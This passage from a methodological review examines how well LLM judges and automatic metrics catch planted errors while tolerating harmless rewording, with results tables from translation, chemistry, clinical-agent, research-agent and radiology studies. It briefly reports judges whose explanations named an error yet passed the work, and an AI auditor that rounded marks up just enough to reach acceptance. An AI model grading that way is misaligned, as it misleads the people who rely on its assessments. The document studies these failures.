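The usual remedy is to have people check the edits, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did. This is hard even for experts. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods. Rules made the simple changes, GPT-4o-mini made those that required understanding the sentence, and two of the researchers, both trained in Classical Chinese, checked at least 100 examples of each kind of change. They agreed on only 67% of the examples. The final set has 1,031 pairs with errors and 334 with harmless changes, such as adding a Chinese name in brackets after its English spelling or dividing the text into sentences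 differently.

An edit can easily change too much. One of the study's prompts illustrates an omitted subject by changing "The Master said, 'The gentleman studies virtue'" to "Said, 'The gentleman studies.'" This removes the subject, "The Master", as intended, but also the object, "virtue", and the study treats an omitted object as a separate type of error.

The starting text can also be wrong. Quinjica and colleagues edited machine translations that had not been verified. One edit, meant to introduce an error, changes "the duke of the state of Zhao" to "the king". But the sentence is about Lord Mengchang, a nobleman of the third century BC, and by then the rulers of Zhao were kings, so the edit may well have corrected a mistake. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, annotators compare the original and altered texts side by side and label each edit valid, invalid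 or ambiguous. As part of this, they check that the original does not already contain the fault.

### Why change only one fact?

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes that the sound and altered versions should differ in only one fact. If the tone or length changes too and the score falls, nobody can tell which change the judge reacted to. Each version also needs a new conversation, so that the model can't compare the two.

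Lavinda tested this on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026. The case was a student experiment that uses hydrogen peroxide to turn cyclohexene into adipic acid, a raw material for nylon. Of the six conversations, one had sound results and five had a deliberate error. Each had three rounds, for 18 responses in total. The first message neutrally asked ChatGPT to calculate the yield and evaluate the work. The second said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what. The third asked for a line-by-line check.

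| Intended error | Why it is wrong | First caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4.80 g of product instead of 2.20 g | The yield would be 121% | First message |
| Melting point of 133–134 °C for a "pure" product | Adipic acid melts about 18 °C higher | First message |
| A carbon–oxygen double bond absorbing infrared light at 3400 cm⁻¹ | It should absorb near 1710 cm⁻¹ | First message |
| About one molecule of peroxide for each molecule of cyclohexene | The reaction needs four | Second message |
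| 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres | This is a thousand times too much for a teaching laboratory | Second message |

Unlike a judge that sees a reference answer, ChatGPT had only the student's results, so it had to notice that they did not fit together or did not fit the chemistry. After the neutral message, it caught three of the five errors. One that it missed, a volume of cyclohexene given in litres instead of millilitres, shows how a calculation can hide an error. ChatGPT accepted the huge amount, concluded that the peroxide would run out first and calculated a believable yield of 51.2%. After the second message it realised that the unit was probably wrong, but it kept the same yield, although the correct figure for 2.75 millilitres is 55.5%. A researcher who recorded only whether ChatGPT noticed the error would have counted this as a success.

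In the sound case, ChatGPT calculated the yield correctly and never withdrew the figure. After the second message it asked for more data, which Lavinda considers reasonable, but in the third round it called the melting point "almost too good" for such a modest yield. That suspicion was unfounded, because a chemist can lose half the product and still have a pure sample. Without the sound case, the message about the teaching assistant would have looked like only an improvement, since it led ChatGPT to both errors it had missed.

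Lavinda concedes that three of the five cases broke the one-fact rule. The wrong melting point came with an added claim that the product was pure. The infrared case replaced a description of the signals with an interpretation of them. The peroxide case changed the volume and added a label for the amount of peroxide that doesn't match it. The stated volume supplies only 0.83 molecules of peroxide for each molecule of cyclohexene, while the label gives the ratio as about one. A model could flag that mismatch even if it couldn't work out how much peroxide the reaction needs.

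Each conversation was run only once. Lavinda coded all the responses alone, knowing which case each came from, and could not find out which model the website was using. The result of three out of five therefore describes only these conversations and is not an estimate of how often any model catches such errors.

The one-fact rule is also hard to apply when a fact appears twice. If an agent's final answer mentions a dose, Ghafouri changes it in both the answer and the order. Otherwise a judge could spot the error from the mismatch without knowing the right dose. Lavinda instead leaves the other numbers unchanged, because a model without a reference could often detect the error only by noticing that the numbers contradict each other.

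### A fault that four checks missed

Statistics on a judge's answers may not show that the test items are broken. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes such a case. Ballı had a language model, DeepSeek, write a correct answer and a false one about each of several hundred Turkish passages, and asked three judges to choose between them. One judge, GLM-5.2, scored about 64%, compared with 96% on a similar test in English.

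Four standard checks made the 32-point gap look real. The low Turkish score first appeared with 50 items and again with 500, which gave Ballı both a replication and a larger sample. Ballı also had a plausible mechanism, because GLM's developers had trained it mostly on Chinese and English. For the fourth check, a controlled experiment, Gemini wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%, and Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble judging DeepSeek's answers.

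Then Ballı read some of DeepSeek's false answers, and none was a proper answer. In 81% of cases the text was the start of a pleasantry, such as the Turkish for "Of course", cut off after a few words. Another 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, so the judge had two identical options, and the rest were other fragments. The cause was a five-token output limit meant for the judges, which only had to reply "A" or "B". DeepSeek's writing, unlike Gemini's, went through the same code. With a higher limit and a stricter prompt, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were usable and GLM scored 100%.

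Ballı argues that the four checks failed because they covered only the judges' behaviour, not the items. This is mostly right, but the answer lengths were a clue. Before reading any of the items, Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı fitted this into the theory, reasoning that very short answers would be hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish, and didn't ask why the lengths differed.

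Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. To have a probability C of seeing at least one bad item when a fraction p of them are bad, a researcher must read at least

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

items. For a 99% chance, that means 13 items if 30% are bad and 44 if 10% are. At the 6% rate that the expert found among the radiology reports, it would take 75. Reading 20 items will therefore expose a broken pipeline but could easily miss a scattering of bad controls.

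Controls made by rule from a reference answer are easier to check, because a program can compare the two texts. To demonstrate this, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and wrote a program that changed the first number in 30 of them and, by design, left the other 20 unchanged. A simple comparison with the originals correctly identified every changed and unchanged sentence, without a language model or a human reader. A researcher can also apply the rule again and confirm that the result matches the control exactly, which shows that nothing else changed.

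This is what Ballı means by saying that such controls come with a test oracle. But the oracle only shows that the rule worked as intended, not whether the new text is wrong. For example, the comparison passes whether "methanol" is replaced with "water" or with its abbreviation, "MeOH".

Ballı contrasts rule-based corruption with having a model write false answers from scratch. Many of the studies above use a method between the two, in which a model edits an existing text. A program can compare those edited versions with the original too, and would show that the gallbladder example had also lost the words "or extrahepatic". Someone who knows radiology would still have to decide whether the loss matters.

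## Do judges lower the score when an error is planted?

Judges often fail to lower the score when an error is planted. In one of the hardest recent tests, the best judges gave the damaged version a lower score only about half the time. In an easier one, a judge made 3 mistakes in 200 cases. Results vary partly because researchers define success differently, and a judge can meet one definition but not the others. Some researchers check only whether the judge detects the error, others whether it takes marks off, and a few whether it takes off more for worse errors.

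### Noticing the error

The judge that made 3 mistakes in 200 cases comes from *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a system that invents software tools for training AI agents. A language model simulates each tool's replies, and the judge checks whether a reply is right for the request. Most of the 200 test cases deliberately mismatched the request and the reply, and the rest were correct. In one example, the request was for statistics on a period that ended before it began. The simulated tool returned results instead of an error message, and the judge caught this.

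Several things made the task easier than grading a chemical procedure. The judge had a written specification of what each tool should accept and return, so it could check a short request and reply against explicit rules. It only had to decide whether the reply was correct, not how many marks it deserved. Castellani and colleagues had also already refined the judge on handmade examples until it reliably caught each type of error. The 200 cases contained similar errors, so the result shows how well the judge finds errors they had prepared it for.

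Ghafouri's hospital test is closer to chemistry, because the planted errors include wrong drugs, wrong quantities and missing steps. Six open-weight judges, with between 8 and 120 billion parameters, read each faulty run and its correct original separately and decided whether it contained an error. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. In most of the faulty runs the final answer had not changed, so there was nothing to notice. With the agent's actions, its reasoning and the replies from the records system in view, the judges flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 6% of the correct ones. These are the detection rates by type of error, averaged over the six judges:

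| Planted error | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 98% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% |
| Required blood test skipped | 95% |
| Dose ten times too large or too small | 93% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 80% |
| Test result ignored | 78% |
| Test result misreported | 49% |

The figure for skipped blood tests overstates how well the judges detected the error. Ghafouri subtracted the share of correct originals flagged from the share of faulty copies flagged. For missing steps, the difference was at most 0.74, so the judges must have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions of those runs. For wrong patients, doses, units and codes, the difference was between 0.83 and 0.93.

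MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, did much worse on doses than the other judges. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size caught them all. Smaller errors, like the peroxide shortage that ChatGPT at first missed in Lavinda's test, may be harder to notice. Ghafouri deleted steps but did not reorder them, so the drop of about 50 points in the QFANG study is still among the most direct evidence on steps in the wrong order.

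Judges had the most trouble catching misreported test results, especially when they could read the agent's reasoning. Access to that reasoning reduced the score difference between correct and faulty runs on these errors by 0.18. Perhaps a confident explanation made the wrong number seem already checked.

### Noticing the error and giving the marks anyway

The judge sometimes passed a run even though its own explanation identified the error. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the patient's record.

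A judge can detect a planted error and still not lower the score enough. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks research papers published in a format designed for AI agents. In 22 of 23 cases of one kind of planted error, the auditor flagged the error as critical but did not lower the mark for that part of the work as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 papers, it also rounded the overall mark up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. The paper suggests having the language model list the faults and a program calculate the grade from them.

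*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with expert markers on students' mathematics, gives two examples in which the judge identified the student's key mistake but still gave too many marks. The errors were the students' own, not planted. The judge tended to be lenient when an argument looked plausible or ended with the right answer, while the experts required every step in the rubric.

Judges may give generous scores partly because of the order in which they write their replies. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a collection of evaluation failures from practice, a judge that has to give the score before the explanation picks a number and then produces reasons for it. This can't account for every case, since some judges explain first and still score generously.

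A judge may object to a faulty answer for a reason unrelated to the fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on a clause that was replaced in a newer version of a document. If any objection counted as a catch, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and a Gemma model caught 76%. When the judge had to say that the clause was no longer in force, the rates fell to 33% and 24%. Nearly all the objections named the right clause, but most gave the wrong reason. The lower figures are uncertain because the program that checked the reasons agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any test that checks only whether the score fell.

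### How often does the score fall?

*Time to REFLECT*, released in May 2026, tests judges of AI agents that search for evidence and write long reports. The researchers made 472 pairs, each with a sound version and a copy containing one planted failure. The failure was in the agent's reasoning, its use of tools such as search engines, or the final report. A judge scored the two versions separately and got the pair right only if it gave the sound version a higher score, so a tie counted as a miss.

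These are the results for four of the fourteen judges, all grading a whole run or report at once:

| Planted failure | Pairs | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | | | |
| Reflection that adds nothing | 40 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| Repeated searches | 29 | 21% | 41% | 38% | 48% |
| Invented or omitted evidence | 71 | 21% | 34% | 20% | 38% |
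| **Tool use** | | | | | |
| Wrong tool | 11 | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% |
| Wrong search terms or irrelevant results | 67 | 49% | 55% | 60% | 28% |
| Claims that the sources do not support | 54 | 52% | 37% | 46% | 24% |
| **Final report** | | | | | |
| Missing or off-topic content | 58 | 29% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| False claims, bad citations or missing evidence | 83 | 37% | 34% | 52% | 43% |
| Poor language | 30 | 27% | 37% | 43% | 43% |
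| Incoherence | 29 | 48% | 48% | 55% | 66% |

No judge did well throughout. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, had the best overall result on reasoning (46%) but was far behind the leaders on tool use. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, had the best overall results on tool use (55%) and reports (48%). GPT-5.4's 91% on wrong tools is ten pairs out of eleven, so it could easily have been much lower with other examples. Some older or smaller judges hardly responded to the planted errors. Qwen3-32B, for example, did not give the sound version a higher score in any of the 140 reasoning pairs.

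These figures measure how often a judge gave the damaged version a lower score, which can differ from how often it noticed the error. Qwen3-32B may have got 0% by giving both versions the same score every time, rather than by preferring the damaged ones. A judge whose scores varied at random would get some pairs right by luck and look better. With a rubric, the judges gave whole marks on a few broad qualities such as coherence, so a judge could notice a small error without thinking it worth a full mark.

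Some of the planted errors were small. One changed only "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations. A sensible marker might well leave the score unchanged, but the test would count that as a miss. Another replaced "selenate" with "selenite" in a claim about fertiliser that enriches crops with selenium. This is the closest example to a wrong reagent, and the judge had no reference answer to compare it with. Selenite can also enrich some crops, so the altered claim may not be clearly false.

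Judges did better when they graded one step or passage at a time. These results are for judges with a rubric:

| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: single step | Report: whole | Report: single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 55% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 56% | 38% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 21% | 40% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 20% | 15% | 34% |

The main claim in *Time to REFLECT*, that even the best judges stay below 55%, therefore applies to whole runs and reports. The improvement from close reading is large, but the test showed the judge the damaged step directly. Someone using a judge on real work wouldn't know which step to show it and would have to have it grade every one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were better at spotting empty reflection and off-topic passages when they had the whole text.

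Developers often use judges to choose the best of several answers. Judges picked out the sound version less often when the researchers put it among four to seven damaged ones than when judges scored a single pair, especially when comparing whole research processes. Judges were most accurate when they saw two versions side by side and were asked to reason first, but this cost more.

### Errors that the rubric does not mention

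A judge may also leave the score unchanged because none of its scoring criteria cover the fact that is wrong. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 13 types of error in AI answers to medical questions, including wrong doses and treatment thresholds. They then scored the original and altered answers with the rubrics from three medical test collections. Each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one.

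Ties were the most common result in all three collections. Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original wins plus half the share of ties. A judge that always gives both answers the same score gets 0.5 on this measure, but would get 0% under the rule in *Time to REFLECT*. The highest paired AUROC was only 0.599, on OpenAI's HealthBench, where the original won about 20 percentage points more often than it lost.

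The errors were mostly serious. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, two per pair, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. The original answers came from OpenAI's o3, and nobody had confirmed that they were free of other errors, but any such errors would appear in both versions of a pair.

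Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. If the criteria for a question about a headache don't mention the dose of paracetamol, a judge that follows them exactly will give a lethal dose and a safe one the same marks. In a separate experiment with known correct answers, Farrow and colleagues removed criteria about specific facts from detailed rubrics. On the errors hardest to detect, the share of ties rose from 4% to 39% and AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662.

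Adding a rubric criterion for each type of planted error helped the judge catch some types. On a set of HealthBench answers, it caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments with these criteria. But it often flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended. It also had an advantage that graders rarely have, because the rubric listed the kinds of error to look for.

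A reference answer partly fills this gap because it gives the judge specific facts to check, and nobody has to predict which ones will be wrong. This may be one reason GPT-5 took so many marks off the corrupted procedures in the QFANG study, even though the rubric had only four broad categories.

### Do worse errors cost more marks?

To test this, researchers need several damaged versions of the same answer in a known order. Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research school EURECOM, made such a series from 100 questions that people had typed into Google and the matching answers, mostly from Wikipedia. Their method has seven steps:

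1. A language model rewords the reference answer. This version is called A0 and should be fully correct.
2. A grammar-parsing program marks phrases in A0 that carry facts, such as dates and quantities.
3. The program drops any phrase that shares an important word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance.
5. The program keeps the highest-ranked ones, for example the top 80%.
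6. It divides these into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important phrases.
7. A language model replaces the first group with plausible but wrong alternatives to make A1. It then changes the second group in A1 to make A2, and so on up to A4.

Each version keeps the errors of the one before. Here is what changed in an answer about Independence Day:

| Version | New errors |
|---|---|
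| A0 | None: Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776 |
| A1 | The date becomes August 5, 1776 |
| A2 | The year becomes 1781, and a vote "two days earlier" becomes "several days earlier" |
| A3 | The federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event", and the vote moves from July 2 to August 2 |
| A4 | British rule becomes Spanish rule, and the new country is "the United States of the Colonies" |

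The question was "Who did the United States win its independence from?" Versions A1 to A3 still give the right answer, Britain, and only A4 gets it wrong. The levels therefore measure how many facts are wrong more than how much the errors matter. The error in A1 is also easy to catch without a reference, because A1 still calls the holiday the Fourth of July.

Gharsallah and colleagues checked the planted errors against ones written by a human expert. For 20 questions, two evaluators compared the expert's version of each level with the automatic one, without knowing which was which. They chose the version that better fitted the intended level, or said that both or neither did. Excluding A0, where the versions were nearly always equally good, 82.5% of the 80 comparisons were ties. The automatic versions did slightly better in the rest, and the researchers concluded that their method was no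 worse than the expert.

However, the two evaluators gave the same response in only 41 of the 80 comparisons, when about 36 would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.113. The comparison is decent evidence that the automatic errors were not obviously worse than the expert's, but weak evidence that either set had the right severity at each level, because the evaluators agreed only slightly more often than chance on which errors fitted.

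### How closely did the scores follow the damage?

The main test used 500 answers, five for each question. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and one of the five answers, and scored that answer's factual correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated two correlations between the level of damage and the score.

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. If x is the level, from 0 to 4, and y is the score, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

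r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A judge that took off the same amount at every level would get −1, and one whose scores had no linear relation to the damage would get 0. Kendall's coefficient, which Bologna and colleagues also used, depends only on the order of the scores. In its simplest form it is

τ = (C − D) / N

where N is the number of pairs of answers, C is the number in which the more damaged answer scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. Suppose a judge gives A0 to A4 the scores 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient is −0.94, because the steps are uneven. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so Kendall's is −0.9.

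| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Claim by claim (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim by claim (variant) | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
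| Claim by claim (variant) | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

On average, every judge gave lower scores to answers with more damage. Prometheus 2 was the weakest judge, although its developers had trained it specifically to grade with rubrics. Its scores changed little from one level of damage to the next, and it often marked down correct answers.

RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation tools, did better by using a language model to split the answer and the reference into single claims, then checking the claims in each text against the other. The score combines the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports with the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers. In the variant, a small model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another checks the claims. Llama 3.3 70B appears in the table both as a judge and as the model that splits up the claims, and the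 claim-splitting method tracked the damage better. So the advantage doesn't come only from using a different language model.

The test does favour counting correct claims, though, because the researchers spread the wrong facts fairly evenly over the four levels, so the count falls in even steps. A judge that scored mainly on whether the question was answered correctly might give the Independence Day versions 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Those scores are defensible, but their Pearson coefficient is only −0.83 and their Kendall coefficient −0.7. The rubric did ask the judges to penalise any inaccuracy, so ignoring a wrong date is harder to defend.

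The judges were also small or mid-sized open models, and the experiments date from 2025. Gharsallah and colleagues published an extended paper in September 2026 but ran no new experiments for it. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would do now.

More recent work suggests that judges still have trouble rating the severity of errors, although the evidence is more limited. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a nine-level scale from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, on which a wrong year for a major event scores 2 and an answer built around the wrong person scores 3. In a pilot, a human rater could reliably tell only six of the nine levels apart and used most of the half-point levels less often. The LLM judges used them even less, so adding levels to a scale won't necessarily make judgments more precise.

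Judges can also penalize minor flaws more heavily than serious ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case in which a judge gave 4 out of 5 to code with a hidden hazard and praised its error handling as defensive. In another case from the paper, a judge failed an agent for not pointing out a stray fragment of punctuation. These two cases can't show how common such mistakes are.

More encouragingly, Ghafouri found that judges were better at flagging the errors with the greatest potential for harm. The difference between faulty and correct runs was 0.16 larger for these errors than for the rest. But this group had only 12 errors, and nine were wrong doses, which the judges caught easily at any level of harm.

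## Can the same judge catch errors and tolerate rewording?

Some judges can both catch errors and tolerate rewording, but most do one much better than the other. In a 2026 test on radiology reports, seven of eight language models caught more than 90% of serious errors, but only one of those seven also accepted more than two-thirds of harmless changes.

A judge can catch errors just by marking every answer down, or tolerate rewording just by marking none down. In a 2024 test, GPT-4-Turbo came close to marking none down.

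### GPT-4-Turbo and the FBI test

Doddapaneni and colleagues designed their test, FBI, to find "blind spots" in LLM judges. The judges they tested are now obsolete, but the test covered many kinds of damage and several ways of judging, and it included harmless changes throughout.

The researchers collected 500 prompts of four kinds: long-form writing, factual questions, instructions with explicit constraints, and reasoning problems. GPT-4-Turbo answered them and then followed instructions to alter its answers. Of the 2,400 altered answers in the final set, 1,884 contain errors of 22 types, including misspellings, wrong names, wrong units and steps in the wrong order, and 516 contain only harmless changes.

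Graduate students compared each of GPT-4-Turbo's altered answers with the original and classed it as valid damage, invalid or harmless. They caught several kinds of failure, including changes of the wrong type and errors that GPT-4-Turbo described in its notes but left out of the answer. Some of the 516 harmless answers were meant to contain errors, but the students thought the changes deserved no penalty. The rest are paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, only a sample of which were checked by people. The harmless set therefore includes some borderline cases and may include a few paraphrases that lost a fact.

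The measure depended on how the judge worked:

| Way of judging | What the judge saw | What counted as missing the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The original and the altered answer, separately | The score did not change |
| Pairwise | Both answers side by side, once in each order | The judge did not choose the original |
| Reference-guided | The altered answer, with the original as the reference | The judge gave full marks |

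For a harmless change, the same outcomes count as successes. The single-answer measure is crude because it depends only on whether the score changed. Taken literally, it counts raising a damaged answer's score as a success.

The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo's score for a single answer stayed the same, as a percentage. An "axis" is a quality that the judge must focus on, such as made-up content in factual answers. A good judge would have low figures in the first four columns and a high one in the last.

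| Instructions to the judge | Long-form | Factual | Constraints | Reasoning | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Explain and give a score | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Add a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Add an axis | 83% | 74% | 75% | 43% | 96% |
| Add an axis and a rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 97% |

When given an axis and a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo didn't penalize 97% of the harmlessly reworded answers, but it also missed 86% of the corruptions in long-form answers and 76% of the factual errors. The rubrics allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which may be part of the reason, since extending the scale to 5 helped slightly.

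Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that GPT-4-Turbo judged single answers better with simple instructions. This is true of the damaged answers, but the simple instructions also made it change more scores that should have stayed the same. Ghafouri's method accounts for both by subtracting how often the judge left the score alone for errors from how often it did so for harmless changes. For factual errors, the difference was 21 percentage points with an axis and a rubric, and 17 with the simple instructions, which asked only for an explanation and a score. For reasoning errors, the differences were 60 and 46 points. The simple instructions did better only on long-form writing, by 14 points to 11. The comparison is rough, because the harmless answers came from all four kinds of task.

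The researchers drew the opposite conclusion for pairwise judging, where detailed rules helped GPT-4-Turbo choose the original over a damaged copy. With an axis and rules, it missed 42% of the factual errors, compared with 52% when it only named the better answer. But the share of harmless pairs it treated as equal fell from 93% to 72%, so the gap between that share and the miss rate narrowed from 41 points to 30. In both cases, the advice about prompting looks different once the harmless answers are included.

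In some misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the error but its score didn't penalise it. Whenever a damaged answer tied with the original, the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check the explanation for any mention of a mistake. This turned up some cases, as Ghafouri later found in the hospital verdicts, but counting them as detected errors improved the results only a little.

### What changed when the judge saw a reference

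With the original answer as a reference, GPT-4-Turbo caught far more damage. These are the percentages of answers to which each judge gave full marks:

| Judge | Long-form | Factual | Constraints | Reasoning | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 7% | 17% | 3% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Prometheus 2 | 51% | 62% | 53% | 12% | 38% |

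Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1–5% of the damaged answers, by far the best result of any judge on those answers, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless ones. When Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of its verdicts, they found that it rarely gave full marks even to very good answers. Gaps in a reference can also make a judge too strict, but they are an unlikely cause here, because the harmless answers were supposed to contain the same facts as the reference.

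Prometheus 2 gave full marks more often to answers with factual errors than to harmlessly reworded ones. The mix of tasks may explain some of this, since Prometheus 2 was much stricter on reasoning than on anything else.

Counting only full marks can also make a judge look worse than it is. A judge that gave every harmless answer 9 out of 10 and every damaged one 3 would separate them perfectly, but it would score 0% in every column of this table. GPT-5 might have scored poorly on this measure in the QFANG study, where the benign control averaged 90.5 out of 100. So the 13% shows that Llama 3 70B rarely gave full marks, but not whether it scored the harmless answers well above the damaged ones.

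### Which differences matter in a radiology report?

In medicine, a harmless change can alter a fact slightly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, built a test around this with 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, alter one aspect of a report at a time, such as the location or size of a finding. In 200 pairs the change could affect the patient's care, and in the other 200 it should not. Clinicians reviewed all the pairs. Here are some of the changes:

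| Aspect | Serious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | A 3 cm mass becomes 8 cm | A breathing tube within 1 cm of the fork in the windpipe is now within 0.9 cm |
| Severity | A mildly enlarged heart becomes severely enlarged | "Severe" enlargement becomes "moderate-to-severe" |
| Certainty | Pneumonia that the X-ray can't confirm becomes definite | A "possible" infiltrate becomes "likely" |
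| Terminology | A cavity suggesting tuberculosis becomes "a hole, suggesting infection" | A "mass" becomes a "lesion" |

For this test, the judge has to recognise synonyms and also distinguish trivial differences from important ones. A millimetre doesn't matter for the tube, but five centimetres matter a great deal for the mass. Some of the labels are debatable, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics might care whether an infiltrate is "possible" or "likely".

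Li and colleagues ran nine automatic metrics on the pairs and averaged the scores for each half. A good metric would score low on the serious errors and high on the harmless changes:

| Metric | Serious errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| AlignScore | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| RadGraph | 81.4 | 58.6 |
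| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Seven of the nine metrics gave the reports with serious errors a higher average score than the harmless ones. Only CheXbert, which checks reports for 14 chest conditions, and GREEN, which uses a language model to find errors, scored the harmless reports higher on average, and the gaps were small.

The design of the test explains part of this. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the serious pairs, so a metric that compares wording found many matches. They often cut the harmless pairs down to the altered phrase, so that a metric could not score well just by matching the text around it. This is a fair test of a metric that counts shared words, but the serious and harmless pairs therefore differ in how much text surrounds the change as well as in how serious it is.

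### How modern judges did on the same reports

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as judges on the same 400 pairs. Each judge listed the differences between the two reports in a pair and labelled each one critical, significant or insignificant. A report counted as seriously wrong if the judge labelled any difference critical or significant. Sensitivity is the share of the 200 serious pairs that a judge flagged as seriously wrong, and tolerance is the share of the 200 harmless pairs in which it listed only insignificant differences.

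They also tested 11 metrics that give a number. A number needs a cut-off before it can become a verdict, and moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for the other. If every report scoring below 80 counts as seriously wrong, the metric will catch more errors than with a cut-off of 60, but it will also condemn more harmless rewordings. For each metric the researchers chose the cut-off θ that made the worse of the two rates as high as possible:

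max over θ of min(sensitivity(θ), tolerance(θ))

Even so, most of the metrics that don't use a language model did worse than guessing, which would get about 50% on each half. BLEU got 19% on both halves, BERTScore 24%, a radiology version of BERTScore 26.5%, RadGraph 28.5% and RaTEScore 35.5%. These low scores again reflect the extra matching text in the serious pairs. AlignScore got 51% on both halves, and CheXbert caught 47% of the errors and accepted 49% of the harmless changes.

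The metrics built on language models generally did better. CRIMSON, trained on 140,000 pairs of reports, caught 75% of the errors and accepted 80.5% of the harmless changes. The corresponding figures were 86.5% and 68.5% for FineRadScore, 80% and 56% for RadFact, and 53.5% and 41.5% for GREEN.

The eight judges used two methods. In the one-pass method, they found and labelled the differences together. In the two-pass method, they first listed the differences, then labelled each in a separate prompt with criteria for that type of difference.

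| Judge | One pass: errors caught | One pass: harmless accepted | Two passes: errors caught | Two passes: harmless accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84% | 98% | 51% |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5% | 64% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 57.5% | 65% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95% | 69.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100% | 23% | 96% | 52.5% |
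| MedGemma-4B | 49% | 9% | 67% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8% | 95.5% | 9% |

With 200 pairs in each half, the margin of error on most of these figures is between 2 and 7 points, too small to explain the large gaps. Hulu-Med-32B, a medical model, caught every serious error in one pass. A test with only corrupted controls would have ranked it first, although it accepted fewer than a quarter of the harmless changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge that did well on both halves, and only in one pass.

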